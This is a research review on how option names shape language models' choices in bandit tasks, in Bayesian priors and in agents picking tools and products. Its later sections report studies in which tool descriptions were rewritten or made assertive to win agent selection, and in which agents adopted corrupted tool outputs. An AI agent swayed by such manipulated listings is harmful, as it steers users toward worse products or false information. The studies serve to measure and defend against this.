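Studies from 2025 and 2026 give mixed answers, and much of the evidence comes from small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they can't flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But the paper counts an override only if an answer matches both the true label and the flipped one, which are always different, so the rate would be zero for any model.

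In the same study, flipped examples only partly overrode the labels' usual meanings. After eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for about 52% of film reviews, although it had labelled more than 90% of them correctly without examples. A single flipped example lowered accuracy on these sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points. The model adopted altered labels less often on news topics, where 21% of its answers followed them and 44% remained correct. The prompt also told the model to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative, so a model that ignored the flipped examples was following its instructions. A bandit arm labelled "Highest Reward" creates a similar conflict when the rewards shown in the prompt contradict its name.

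Other results vary with the task and the number of examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with about 1.2 billion weights learned flipped labels in tasks that depend on understanding a passage. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels for financial news but needed many more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very badly on a navigation puzzle with "yes" and "no" swapped, and fine-tuning did much better. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models detect illicit advertising, found that models eventually did as well with inverted labels as with the original ones in one setting, but in another they still did much better with meaningful labels than with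 abstract ones.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports cases where models followed the examples too closely. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights saw eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then had to classify a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples used both labels. With one "dog" label among the eight, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 42%. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

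Liu's results mainly show that examples can determine which words count as answers. A sensible reader might also answer "foo" after eight examples that used only nonsense words. A bandit prompt already lists every allowed name, including those of untried arms, so this effect can't explain why a model prefers one listed name to another.

These studies make it unlikely that a model's expectations about names are fixed. Models can act against a word's meaning if the prompt contains enough contrary evidence, and how much they need depends on the model and the task. In a bandit problem, the model also has to collect that evidence itself.

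### What happens after pre-training

All three models in the semantic bandit had gone through post-training, when developers train a model to follow instructions and respond as users want. This training could strengthen a preference for positive words or even create one. Austin and colleagues mention a known "positivity bias" in language models, but the study they cite is about sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is different from expecting a field called "Phenomenal" to produce more wheat.

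Wei and colleagues tested the effect of label meaning more directly by comparing Google's PaLM models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions. With meaningless labels, tuning improved the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, the original models' accuracy, measured against the usual labels, fell as low as 31%, but the tuned models never dropped below chance. Tuning thus helped the models learn new labels but made them less likely to go against the meanings of familiar ones.

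That fits the tuning data, in which the labels were ordinary words used in their ordinary senses. Liu found something similar in one newer model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which relied less on one-sided examples when the prompt used its chat format, though the effect differed between model families. Neither comparison involved rewards, and post-training has changed a great deal since PaLM. A direct test would give a model the same bandit names before and after post-training and compare its first choices.

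### Looking inside the model

The middle steps of the explanation concern a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights use labelled examples. Some components store the class of each example's sentence at the position of its label. Other components then match a new sentence to the stored classes and copy the corresponding labels towards the answer.

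The margin, which measures the model's preference for the right label, is the log probability of that label minus the log probability of the wrong one. With real words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, the margin was about three times as large as with arbitrary labels. In two of the models it reached 5.4, which makes the right label about 220 times as probable as the wrong one.

Gao and Gao also ran each prompt with the two words exchanged, which makes it possible to separate the influence of the examples from that of the words' meanings. Suppose that the examples contribute E to the margin and the meanings contribute M, and that the two simply add up. The label that the examples support then leads by E + M with the natural words and by E − M with the exchanged ones, so

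$$E = \frac{\text{natural} + \text{exchanged}}{2}, \qquad M = \frac{\text{natural} - \text{exchanged}}{2}$$

The components that read the examples accounted for the part of the margin that followed the examples, while the part that followed word meaning came from outside this circuit. The two influences therefore run through at least partly different components, which would help explain how a model can register contrary evidence and still favour a word. In one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the models that followed flipped labels more also had label-suppressing components that acted more strongly against word meaning. This could be how a model overrides a prior, although the comparison covers only four model sizes.

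The same calculation could work for a bandit. A researcher could fix the reward history, with one arm averaging 25 over two tries and another averaging 50 over four, and swap only the names. The change in the model's probabilities would measure how much the names affect its choice at that point in the run. Because the history is fixed, the result wouldn't depend on how well the model explores.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) also looks for value in activations, but value there means the model's chance of answering correctly, not the expected payoff of an arm called "Dragon". The paper describes "value neurons", a small group whose activity tracks how well the model can expect to do from its current state. The researchers found them with a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would earn a reward.

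*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) studies strategic games, a setting closer to a choice between options. It trains probes to predict a model's move and, separately, the move the incentives favour. These moves are often the same, so the probes can look related even if the model has no shared representation of them. When the researchers scrambled the data but kept that correlation, the median angle between the probes' directions was about 55°, instead of the 90° expected of unrelated directions. A probe for expected reward in option names would face the same problem, because training it on names like "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive" might teach it to detect only praise and criticism.

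Finding an association in the activations also doesn't prove that it affects the choice. In Liu's experiment with one-sided examples, the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B encoded the correct animal almost perfectly, but the later layers overrode it and accuracy fell to 0%. To show that an association affects the choice, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Liu did this by copying activations from prompts with correctly labelled examples into prompts with one-sided ones. Copying the activations from five layers recovered 89% of the lost probability of the right answer.

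### Testing the training-data explanation

OLMo is the best candidate for a test because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the model's training data, and Austin and colleagues have already measured the model's choices. Researchers have counted words in training data before. Min and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that in-context performance correlates strongly with how often the relevant terms appear in the training text.

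For bandit names, the count would have to include outcomes. A researcher could collect passages about choices and their results, mark each result as good or bad, and give every name w a score:

$$A(w) = \log \frac{N(w,\text{good}) \,/\, N(w,\text{bad})}{N(\text{good}) \,/\, N(\text{bad})}$$

N(w, good) is the number of passages that contain the name w and a good result, and N(good) is the number of all passages with a good result. If good results are twice as common as bad ones overall, a name with 300 good passages and 150 bad ones scores 0, because it matches the overall ratio. A name with 600 good passages and 100 bad ones has three times the overall ratio, so it scores log 3, or about 1.1.

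The researcher would then show OLMo many pairs of names with no reward history, in both orders, and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the name with the higher score. The most informative pairs would be words with different scores that people rate as equally positive. If the scores still predicted OLMo's choices, a specific link with outcomes would be a better explanation than a general preference for positive words. The researcher would also have to control for how common each word is, since a model may assign higher probability to common words whatever they mean.

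Even a strong correlation wouldn't show the cause. Deserts are mentioned near failed harvests because they do produce poor harvests, so a model could avoid "Arid Desert" by reasoning from what it knows about rainfall and soil, without relying on that word pairing. Rank words suit this test less well, because a model that understands "highest" can follow the label whatever the counts are.

Changing the training data would give a clearer answer. A researcher could take two copies of the same OLMo model and train each a little further on articles about two invented regions, Velmar and Dostrin. In the first copy's articles, Velmar would have good harvests and Dostrin poor ones, and the names would be swapped in the second copy's articles. Both copies would then choose between fields with those names. If their preferences were opposite, the articles must have caused the difference, because the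 copies would be otherwise identical.

A variant could separate facts from connotations. The articles would praise Velmar's scenery and food and criticise Dostrin's, without mentioning farming. If the model then predicted better harvests in Velmar, that would show that pleasant associations alone can create a semantic prior. Repeating the test after post-training would show whether that stage strengthens or weakens the preference.

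## When is it worth trusting a name?

In a standard bandit problem, the only useful information is the record of past choices and their rewards. Austin and colleagues therefore count any influence of an arm's name as a departure from "normative reward-driven decision-making". By that standard, a model that plants "Productive Grassland" first because of its name has gone slightly wrong, even if the grassland is the best field. Later in the paper, though, they call semantic priors "often desirable" and suggest that these priors may be the reason to use a language model instead of a classical algorithm.

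The strict standard fits problems in which names have no connection to rewards and the agent knows it. Even then it is slightly too strict, because the agent has to try some arm first, and choosing that arm by name is no worse than choosing it at random. Using the name does harm only if it keeps the agent from trying the other arms.

A Bayesian would say that an agent should rely on names to the extent that they are reliable in its setting. An agent that has seen no rewards still has to expect something, and expecting the same reward from a desert as from grassland is also an assumption, usually a worse one. The prompt in the semantic bandit gives the model no information about how reliable the names are.

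### Is "Highest Reward" a cue or a statement?

A label such as "Highest Reward" is close to a plain statement, unlike "Arid Desert". It appears in the same prompt as the goal and the number of turns, so a model that trusts those has some reason to trust the label too. But the prompt also describes each arm's average reward as "fixed but unknown", which is hard to reconcile with a label that reveals the ranking. Names can also be inaccurate, and a shop called Best Prices may charge more than any other in town.

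If the label counts as a statement, a model that starts with the 25-unit arm has been misinformed and has done nothing wrong yet. This defence doesn't cover a model that has read a warning that names may mislead, and OLMo still lost 432.5 of a possible 500 units after such a warning. The defence also leaves open whether the model should have checked the label by trying another arm, which depends on how much reward it would lose by checking.

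### How reliable does a name have to be?

The semantic bandit has three noiseless arms and ten turns. An agent that tries each arm once and then keeps choosing the best has a regret of 0.15, whatever order it tries them in, so a good name doesn't lower regret just by leading the agent to try the best arm first. Good names lower regret only if they lead the agent to leave an arm untried, and bad names raise it in the same way.

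An agent that always chooses the best name scores 0 when the names are right and 1 when the best and worst names are swapped. If the names are right with probability p, its average regret is 1 − p, which is below 0.15 only if p is above 85%. Over T turns, trying every arm costs 75 units out of a possible 50T, or 1.5/T, so following the name is better only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1.5}{T}$$

The threshold is 50% with three turns, 98.5% with 100 turns, and 99.85% with 1,000 turns. It rises because a mistake loses more reward with every turn, while checking loses 75 units however long the run is.

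The threshold also depends on how the unreliable names are assigned to the arms. If they are assigned at random instead of in reverse, following them loses 0.5 on average, and the threshold over ten turns drops from 85% to 70%.

These two agents are extremes. An agent that knew how the experimenters arrange the names could do better than either:

| Strategy over ten turns | Names right | Names swapped |
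|---|---|---|
| Always choose the best name | 0 | 1 |
| Try every arm, then keep the best | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Try the best and worst names, then keep the better arm | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Try the best name, and switch to the worst name if it pays 25 | 0 | 0.10 |

The last strategy also requires knowing the possible payoffs, so that the agent can recognise 25 as a bad one. When right and swapped names are equally common, its regret averages 0.05, a third of that of an agent that ignores names. The names are still informative even though "Highest" is wrong half the time, because the middle name is always right and the other two, when wrong, are simply swapped. The models in the experiment had no way of knowing the possible payoffs or how the names were assigned.

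When rewards are noisy, an agent needs more tries to check which arm is best. In the study's noisiest setting, a single try of the 50-unit arm yields more than a single try of the 75-unit arm about 8% of the time. Trying every arm twice cuts that to about 2% but lowers the agent's reward by 0.30, so the threshold for following the name drops to 70%. With noisy rewards, a reliable name can also help the agent decide between two arms whose observed averages are close.

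More arms have a similar effect. If K arms have evenly spaced payoffs, trying each once loses K/(2T), so with ten turns the threshold is 75% for five arms and 50% for ten. When there are more arms than turns, an agent can't try them all, and even a moderately reliable name helps it choose which to skip.

### Names as imaginary observations

An agent doesn't have to choose between obeying a name and ignoring it. In Bayesian statistics, one common way to express partial trust is to treat the prior as a number of imaginary observations and average them with the real ones. If a name suggests a reward of m, and the agent trusts it as much as κ real tries, its estimate after n rewards r₁ to r_n is

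$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\kappa\, m + \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{\kappa + n}$$

The prior's share of the estimate is κ/(κ + n), which shrinks as real rewards come in.

Suppose the name "Highest" suggests a reward of 80 and "Intermediate" suggests 50, but "Highest" actually gives 25. With κ = 4, the estimate for "Highest" falls from 80 to 69 after one try, then to 61.7, 56.4, 52.5 and 49.4. An agent that always picks the highest estimate therefore switches arms after the fifth try, or after the second if κ = 1. With κ = 10 it would need 13 tries, so it stays with the worst arm for the whole ten-turn run.

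Lowering κ doesn't help an arm whose name makes it look bad, because an arm the agent never tries produces no real rewards to average in. Exploration algorithms such as UCB1 are meant to deal with this by adding an uncertainty bonus that favours arms with few tries. But counting imaginary observations as real ones shrinks that bonus too.

Imaginary observations that underrate the best arm can keep an algorithm from choosing it for a long time. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and n imaginary observations place the best arm 0.2 below its rival. In the version of UCB whose bonus grows with the logarithm of the current round t, the algorithm chooses the best arm only when √(2 log t / n) exceeds 0.2, even if the rival's average is known exactly. With 100 imaginary observations, that takes about eight rounds. With 500 it takes about 22,000, and with 1,000 almost 500 million.

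*Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives a general result of this kind for two arms. If the starting data favour the wrong arm, a UCB algorithm that treats them as real may not try the better arm for a number of rounds exponential in 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the arms' mean rewards. A UCB algorithm that discards the data has regret that grows only about as fast as 1/Δ. But if the starting data are accurate, the algorithm that uses them has no regret.

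### The price of a confidently wrong prior

There is also a minimum price. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, study models of how a drug moves through the body. Such a model can recommend a chemotherapy dose from one blood measurement, taken during a first cycle at the standard dose. Their lower bound concerns a prior that puts probability 1 − ε on the wrong one of K arms and spreads the rest evenly over the others. It assumes rewards of 1 or 0, a gap of Δ between arms, and an agent that never favours an arm it considers less likely to be best. For some bandit of this kind, the expected regret before the agent identifies the best arm, with a chance of error δ, is at least

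$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,L_0 - 2\log(2.4\,\delta) - 1}{4D}$$

where D = log(1 + Δ) − log(1 − Δ) depends only on the gap, and L₀ = log(K − 1) + log((1 − ε)/ε) measures how strongly the prior favours the wrong arm over the best one.

Their example has eight doses, 80% confidence in a wrong one, a gap of 0.2 and an error chance of 1%. The bound is about 6.02, equivalent to about 30 treatment cycles at a dose that is worse by 0.2.

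The agent would need most of those cycles even without the wrong prior. If it starts with equal confidence in all eight doses, L₀ is zero and the same formula gives about 20 cycles to become 99% sure. The wrong prior adds about ten. Raising the misplaced confidence from 80% to 99% adds only about ten more, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the odds.

The benefit of a good prior depends on how much uncertainty it removes. With eight equally likely doses, the uncertainty is log 8, or 2.08 units. Shufaro and colleagues estimate that a drug model could remove up to 0.77 units, which would cut the number of cycles needed for a given average regret by a factor of up to about 1.6. Their theory determines this reduction only up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also point out that a model can predict rewards badly and still be useful. Raising every arm's estimate equally does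 no harm, but a small error that reverses the ranking of two arms can matter a lot. Similarly, a farmer could give every field a flattering name without doing harm, as long as the better fields got the more flattering names.

A lower bound gives the least regret that any such agent must incur, and a particular algorithm can incur far more. Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies*, give a bandit algorithm old rewards from a related problem and a limit on how far the old averages may differ from the new ones. In one simulation, the best arm has an average reward of 0.6 and the second-best 0.5. The algorithm starts with 500 old samples per arm, drawn with averages of 0.40 for the best arm and 0.51 for the second. It allows for a difference of only 0.05, so it treats roughly 0.45 as the highest average the best arm could have. It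 chose the second arm on almost every round, and its regret grew linearly.

The theorem behind this simulation only stops giving a guarantee; it doesn't prove that regret must grow linearly. The researchers add, without proof, that a bounded number of old samples can't worsen the normal long-run rate, so with 500 samples the regret line should eventually bend. It hadn't clearly done so within 100,000 rounds, so the eventual bend would hardly help an agent with ten turns.

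It is also dangerous to underrate the best arm, as happens with the name "Lowest", whereas the guarantee still holds if old data make every arm look better than it is. When the old data put the best arm at 0.49, the estimate was still too low, but it was close enough to the second arm's 0.5 for the algorithm's allowance to make up the difference, and regret stayed below that of an algorithm without old data.

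Prevost and colleagues also show that, without a known limit on the error in the old data, no algorithm can both benefit from that data and keep its usual guarantee for every possible error. Something similar seems to apply to names, although they are not old samples. An agent needs some outside reason to think that the names are roughly right before it can safely skip an arm.

### Language-model guesses inside classical algorithms

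Engineers can make this trust explicit by asking a language model for estimates and leaving the choice to a bandit algorithm. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee et al., 2026) describes such a system on a Korean comics platform that shows readers' comments to attract people to new titles. GPT-4.1 read each comment and estimated how likely people were to click on it. The system converted each estimate into 40 imaginary showings, so a comment with an estimate of 0.30 started with 12 imaginary clicks and 28 imaginary non-clicks. It then used Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each arm and picks the arms with the highest draws.

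The researchers compared two kinds of estimate with a neutral prior over four weeks, with about 595,000 users in each group. The Gender Prior adjusted for how men and women might respond to a comment. The Content Prior favored comments that expressed what was distinctive about a title. Among comments that had been shown 10 to 49 times before, the Gender Prior raised the click rate by 9.5% and the Content Prior raised it by 7.8%. Across all showings, the Gender Prior's gain of 1.5% could have been chance, and the Content Prior lowered clicks by 5.7%.

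GPT-4.1's judgement about content may have been sensible, but the reward was clicks, and comments with higher content scores didn't reliably attract more of them. The people who did click on those comments were slightly more likely to go on to read the comic, although that difference was also borderline.

Wrong guesses also lasted unusually long in this system. Every hour, it combined the 40 imaginary showings with the real ones from only the past seven days. The median comment had 12 showings in a week, so the guess kept about 77% of the weight (40/52) however long the comment had been available. This may partly explain why the Content Prior still reduced clicks by 4.2% among comments with at least 200 previous showings. Both priors also concentrated showings on a smaller set of comments.

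*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) takes the opposite approach in a system that sends each user request to one of several language models. Its priors come from past performance data rather than a language model's guesses, but an operator sets their strength in the same way, as a number of imaginary observations. The system gradually forgets old information, including the prior, whose weight falls to about 5% after 1,000 requests. It also raises the uncertainty bonus of any option it hasn't used for a while. This bonus is what matters for an option with an unpromising name, because it eventually makes the system try that option again.

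In Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, the guesses keep arriving throughout the run. The algorithm, LinUCB, is a version of UCB that predicts rewards from numerical features. After each round, GPT-4o-mini guesses what the unchosen arms would have paid, and LinUCB counts each guess as a tenth of a real observation. The table gives regret after 100 rounds, in each task's own units:

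| Source of guesses | News articles | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 265 |
| General question about an arm's reward | 35 | 295 |
| Question about which articles the user would click | 26 | – |
| General question with mushroom descriptions added | – | 365 |

Asking the model a concrete question about news turned a small loss into a 19% improvement. On the mushroom task, which heavily penalises eating a poisonous mushroom, the model's guesses raised regret by 11% to 38%. Its guesses for the same action flipped between the best and worst possible rewards. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences of three to nine missed clicks in the news task are weak evidence.

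The paper's formula for bias shows where such guesses do most harm. If an arm has n real observations and m guesses of weight w, all wrong by b, the error in its estimate is roughly

$$\frac{m\,w\,b}{n + m\,w}$$

After 100 rounds with each guess weighted at 0.1, an arm that the algorithm has chosen 20 times also has 80 guesses, which supply 29% of its total weight. An arm chosen once has 99 guesses, which supply 91%. Wrong guesses therefore have the most influence on the arms that the algorithm rarely chooses.

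Pershin and colleagues tried to guard against bad guesses by reducing their weight whenever GPT-4o-mini predicted rewards poorly. This check compares guesses with rewards on chosen arms only, so it can't catch a mistake about an arm that the algorithm never picks. On the news task, regret rose from 26 to 33 with the check. The prediction errors they report would give a weight between about 0.13 and 0.18, which is higher than the fixed weight of 0.1. This doesn't fit their conclusion that the check gave too little weight to useful guesses, and chance explains the increase at least as well.

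The value of a language model's reward estimates seems to depend on whether language determines the reward. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate each arm's reward several times and used the spread of its answers as the uncertainty bonus. On an invented film-recommendation task where rewards depended on text, the best version of this method had a regret of 2.6, against 10.2 for LinUCB. LinUCB did better when rewards were a simple linear function of numbers. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had a language model predict rewards while a classical algorithm chose. They report that on real text data, in tasks where the arms had no useful meaning, this approach did significantly better than letting the model choose directly.

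A program can also use the meaning of names without assuming in advance that it predicts rewards. It can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and let an ordinary bandit algorithm learn which regions of that space give high rewards. Berdica and colleagues found that such algorithms matched or exceeded the accuracy of the language-model methods at a fraction of the cost. The algorithm starts with no estimate specific to deserts, but if one arid field has a high reward, it raises its estimate for other arid fields. It needs enough rounds to learn this connection, and with three arms and ten turns there is almost nothing to generalise to.

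### How people combine a hint with experience

People also have to decide whether to trust advice, such as a restaurant recommendation. In *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task* (Su, Ho and Gureckis, 2025), 63 people each played 15 games, with five arms and 20 choices per game. Most games displayed a written hint throughout, such as a statement that a particular arm was the best. People chose the best arm more often when the hint was helpful and less often when it was misleading.

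When the hint correctly named the best arm, people usually started with that arm and then spent five to seven turns exploring the others. This was a reasonable way to guard against false hints. In the game that the paper describes, the arms have average rewards of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70, so trying the other four once adds 150 points of regret, or 12.5% of the possible 1,200. If a false hint could name the worst arm, following hints blindly would be better than trying every arm once only if the hints were right more than 87.5% of the time. Three of the four hints listed for that game, or 75%, are true.

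The researchers also built a Bayesian agent that treats the hint as a second prior. For possible arm averages μ, a history h and a hint l, its belief is

$$P(\mu \mid h, l) \propto P_0(\mu)\; P(h \mid \mu)\; e^{\gamma f_l(\mu)}$$

The function f is 0 where the hint is true and negative where it is false, and γ is the weight that the agent gives to hints. This works for vague hints, such as "Arm 1 is around 40", where f falls gradually. For a definite claim like "Arm 3 is the best", f is minus infinity wherever the claim is false, so the agent rules those cases out for any positive γ. If the claim is false, no amount of experience could then correct the agent. An agent that suspects some hints are false would have to give the cases that contradict a hint a small probability instead of zero.

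People learned to overcome the false hint, unlike in earlier studies that Su and colleagues cite, where instructions biased how people interpreted later evidence. But this hint was mild. It ranked the 20-point arm above the 60-point arm and left out the 70-point arm, so a player could believe it to the end and still find the best option.

The study also included Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on records of psychology experiments to choose as people do. Its choices were much closer to people's than the Bayesian agent's were, and it too explored after a correct hint. So a language model can check a claim that it has no specific reason to doubt, at least after training on human examples. OLMo, by contrast, chose the item called "Highest" 200 times out of 200. The two tests are hard to compare, though, because the false labels in the semantic bandit give the worst arm a favorable name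 and the best arm an unfavorable one. Giving people the same three arms, with "Highest" on the one that pays 25, would show whether they check that label as readily.

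## Do names steer agents that choose tools and products?

Language-model agents now choose among named products, hotels and tools for real users. A tool is an outside program, such as a weather service, that the model can call to do something it can't do alone. A bad choice can cost the user money, whereas a model that planted the wrong field in the semantic bandit lost only points.

An agent also has less chance to learn from these choices than from a bandit. A shopping agent often makes a single choice, such as a hotel, and only the user finds out whether it was good. An agent that calls a tool sees the output but may not recognise when it is bad. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the output of three tools and tested 14 models. On average, the models adopted 68% of the false web-search results, although in their written reasoning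 they sometimes questioned a result or even stated the correct answer.

In a shop or a catalogue of tools, the options are also named by sellers or developers who want the agent to choose them, whereas experimenters assigned the names in the semantic bandit.

### Changing only a tool's name

A model usually can't see a tool's code. It reads a listing with the tool's name, a description and the inputs the tool needs, such as an email address. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers have to change only the name.

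Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, did this with ten groups of five interchangeable tools, for tasks such as translation and weather forecasting. They rotated the order of the list so that every tool came first equally often. With K tools, of which the model chooses tool i in a share P_i of cases, their measure of bias is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

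This measure is the share of choices that would have to change for all the tools to be chosen equally often. It is 0.8 for a model that always picks the same tool out of five. The seven main models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, so they clearly chose some tools more often than others.

Names explained little of this. The researchers replaced the names with random strings or shuffled them within a group. This affected the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 less, and less consistently, than changing the descriptions did. Scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their inputs changed 45% of Gemini's choices on average.

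Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, ran a similar test on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with written reasoning off or at a minimum. They offered three tools that differed in only one part of the listing. Changing the tool's name from a rarer form to a more common one had a statistically clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates. The name of the server, which identifies the tool's provider, had a clear effect in 19 of 29. The median clear effect of the server name multiplied the odds of selection by about 4.4. Changes to the inputs had even larger effects.

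A tool's position in the list may have hidden some effects of its name. When Li and colleagues offered just two tools for placing an order and varied only the names, all five models picked the first tool in 92% to 100% of trials. Each name came first half the time, so each was picked in about half the trials. The models may have had no preference between the names, or a preference too weak to overcome their tendency to pick the first tool.

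Renaming a single input sometimes greatly changed how often the models chose a tool. When the researchers renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the models chose that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was named "receiver", they chose it in 35% to 51%. Avoiding the tool with "recipient_id" was sensible, because an ID is probably not an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field.

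Li and colleagues compared ordinary labels, and Blankenstein and colleagues used random strings or names that already belonged to other tools. Neither study shows what would happen if one of two identical tools had a flattering name like "Phenomenal".

### Changing only the shop or the brand

Names have much stronger effects when the model knows something about them. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, and identified which websites each model preferred among items that met the same requirements. They then paired an item from a preferred site with one from a site the model tended to avoid, and swapped the site labels without changing the titles or content.

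In shopping, the models chose an item 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried the preferred site's label. The increase was 9 to 21 points for papers and 3 to 24 points for hotels, where some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. These results are the clearest evidence that a name alone can steer a realistic choice. But the pairs were chosen to set a site the model favoured against one it avoided, so the effect would probably be smaller for two arbitrary shops.

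Agents chose worse items more often when those items came from preferred sites. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only the trials in which the agent selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. They chose it 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% when both sites were neutral. The items were real search results that also differed in other ways, so the site names may not explain the whole gap.

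In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave language models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This nearly isolates the effect of the name, but each product also had its own short, neutral description.

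The preference was weaker than that score suggests. In a choice between two products, the smallest advantage that Chu and Hou gave an invented brand raised its share of recommendations from about 5% to between 64% and 80%, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. They estimate that the invented brand would win half the time with a lead of 0.075 stars or a discount of 7.3%. These figures are averages across models that differed widely. With a better rating alone, the invented brand never won more than about 43% of Claude's recommendations.

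The models may have been avoiding unfamiliar names rather than favouring familiar ones. Chu and Hou argue against this because a small advantage was enough for an unfamiliar product to overcome the preference. But that shows only that any penalty for unfamiliar names is small, and a small penalty is enough to decide a tie. Their better evidence is that Anker cables were harder to beat than Duracell batteries, which a uniform penalty wouldn't explain.

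### Creating a preference for an invented name

An experiment by Song and colleagues closely resembles the earlier proposal to train models on articles about invented regions. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with a different invented shop name, such as "Kelto" and "Varnis". When one name accompanied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose the product with that name 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. When the name accompanied the better product in 20% of pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split, they had no preference.

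The names had no meaning beforehand, so the training must have created the preference. Preferring a shop that usually sells the better product is reasonable when nothing else distinguishes two offers. The experiment used rewarded comparisons, so it doesn't show that pre-training on ordinary text has the same effect.

Blankenstein and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool, and the tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The text repeated the tool's description as well as its name, so either could have caused the increase.

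### Changing the description too

The largest effects on tool choice come from studies that changed the tools' descriptions, so they provide little evidence about names. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two copies of the same tool, with names that differed only in a final 1 or 2. Adding an assertive recommendation to one description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use that copy more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11. The researchers tested the tools in both orders because GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

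Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, changed names and descriptions together. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite both, using feedback on how often an agent chose the tool. For comparison, they also added fixed promotional text to the description and left the name alone. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model chose the tool, out of five:

| Model | Original listing | Name and description rewritten | Only description changed |
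|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Gemini | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |

For five of the six models, changing only the description worked better. This shows that a large increase doesn't require a new name, but the comparison doesn't measure what the name contributed because the two versions used different text.

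Labels and position also influence which products agents choose in shopping experiments. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows and randomly varied their positions, badges, prices and ratings. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it.

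In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's text. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, but three-quarters of the individual tests showed no statistically significant change. Allouah and colleagues call the rewritten text a description in one place and a title in another. If the AI rewrote the title, this test comes closer to changing a name than the paper's main account suggests.

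Choice rates can also hide how strong an influence is, because no option can win more than 100% of the time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added one promotional sentence to a product's description and then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the product's share of choices when it costs a fraction g more than its rival, the value of the sentence is

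$$\text{PE} = \inf\{g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\}$$

or the smallest price premium that cancels its effect. At equal prices, six versions of the test each gave the promoted product at least 95% of choices. But the premium needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. The product names stayed the same, so these figures are not prices for a name. Chu and Hou's 7.3% discount is closer to one.

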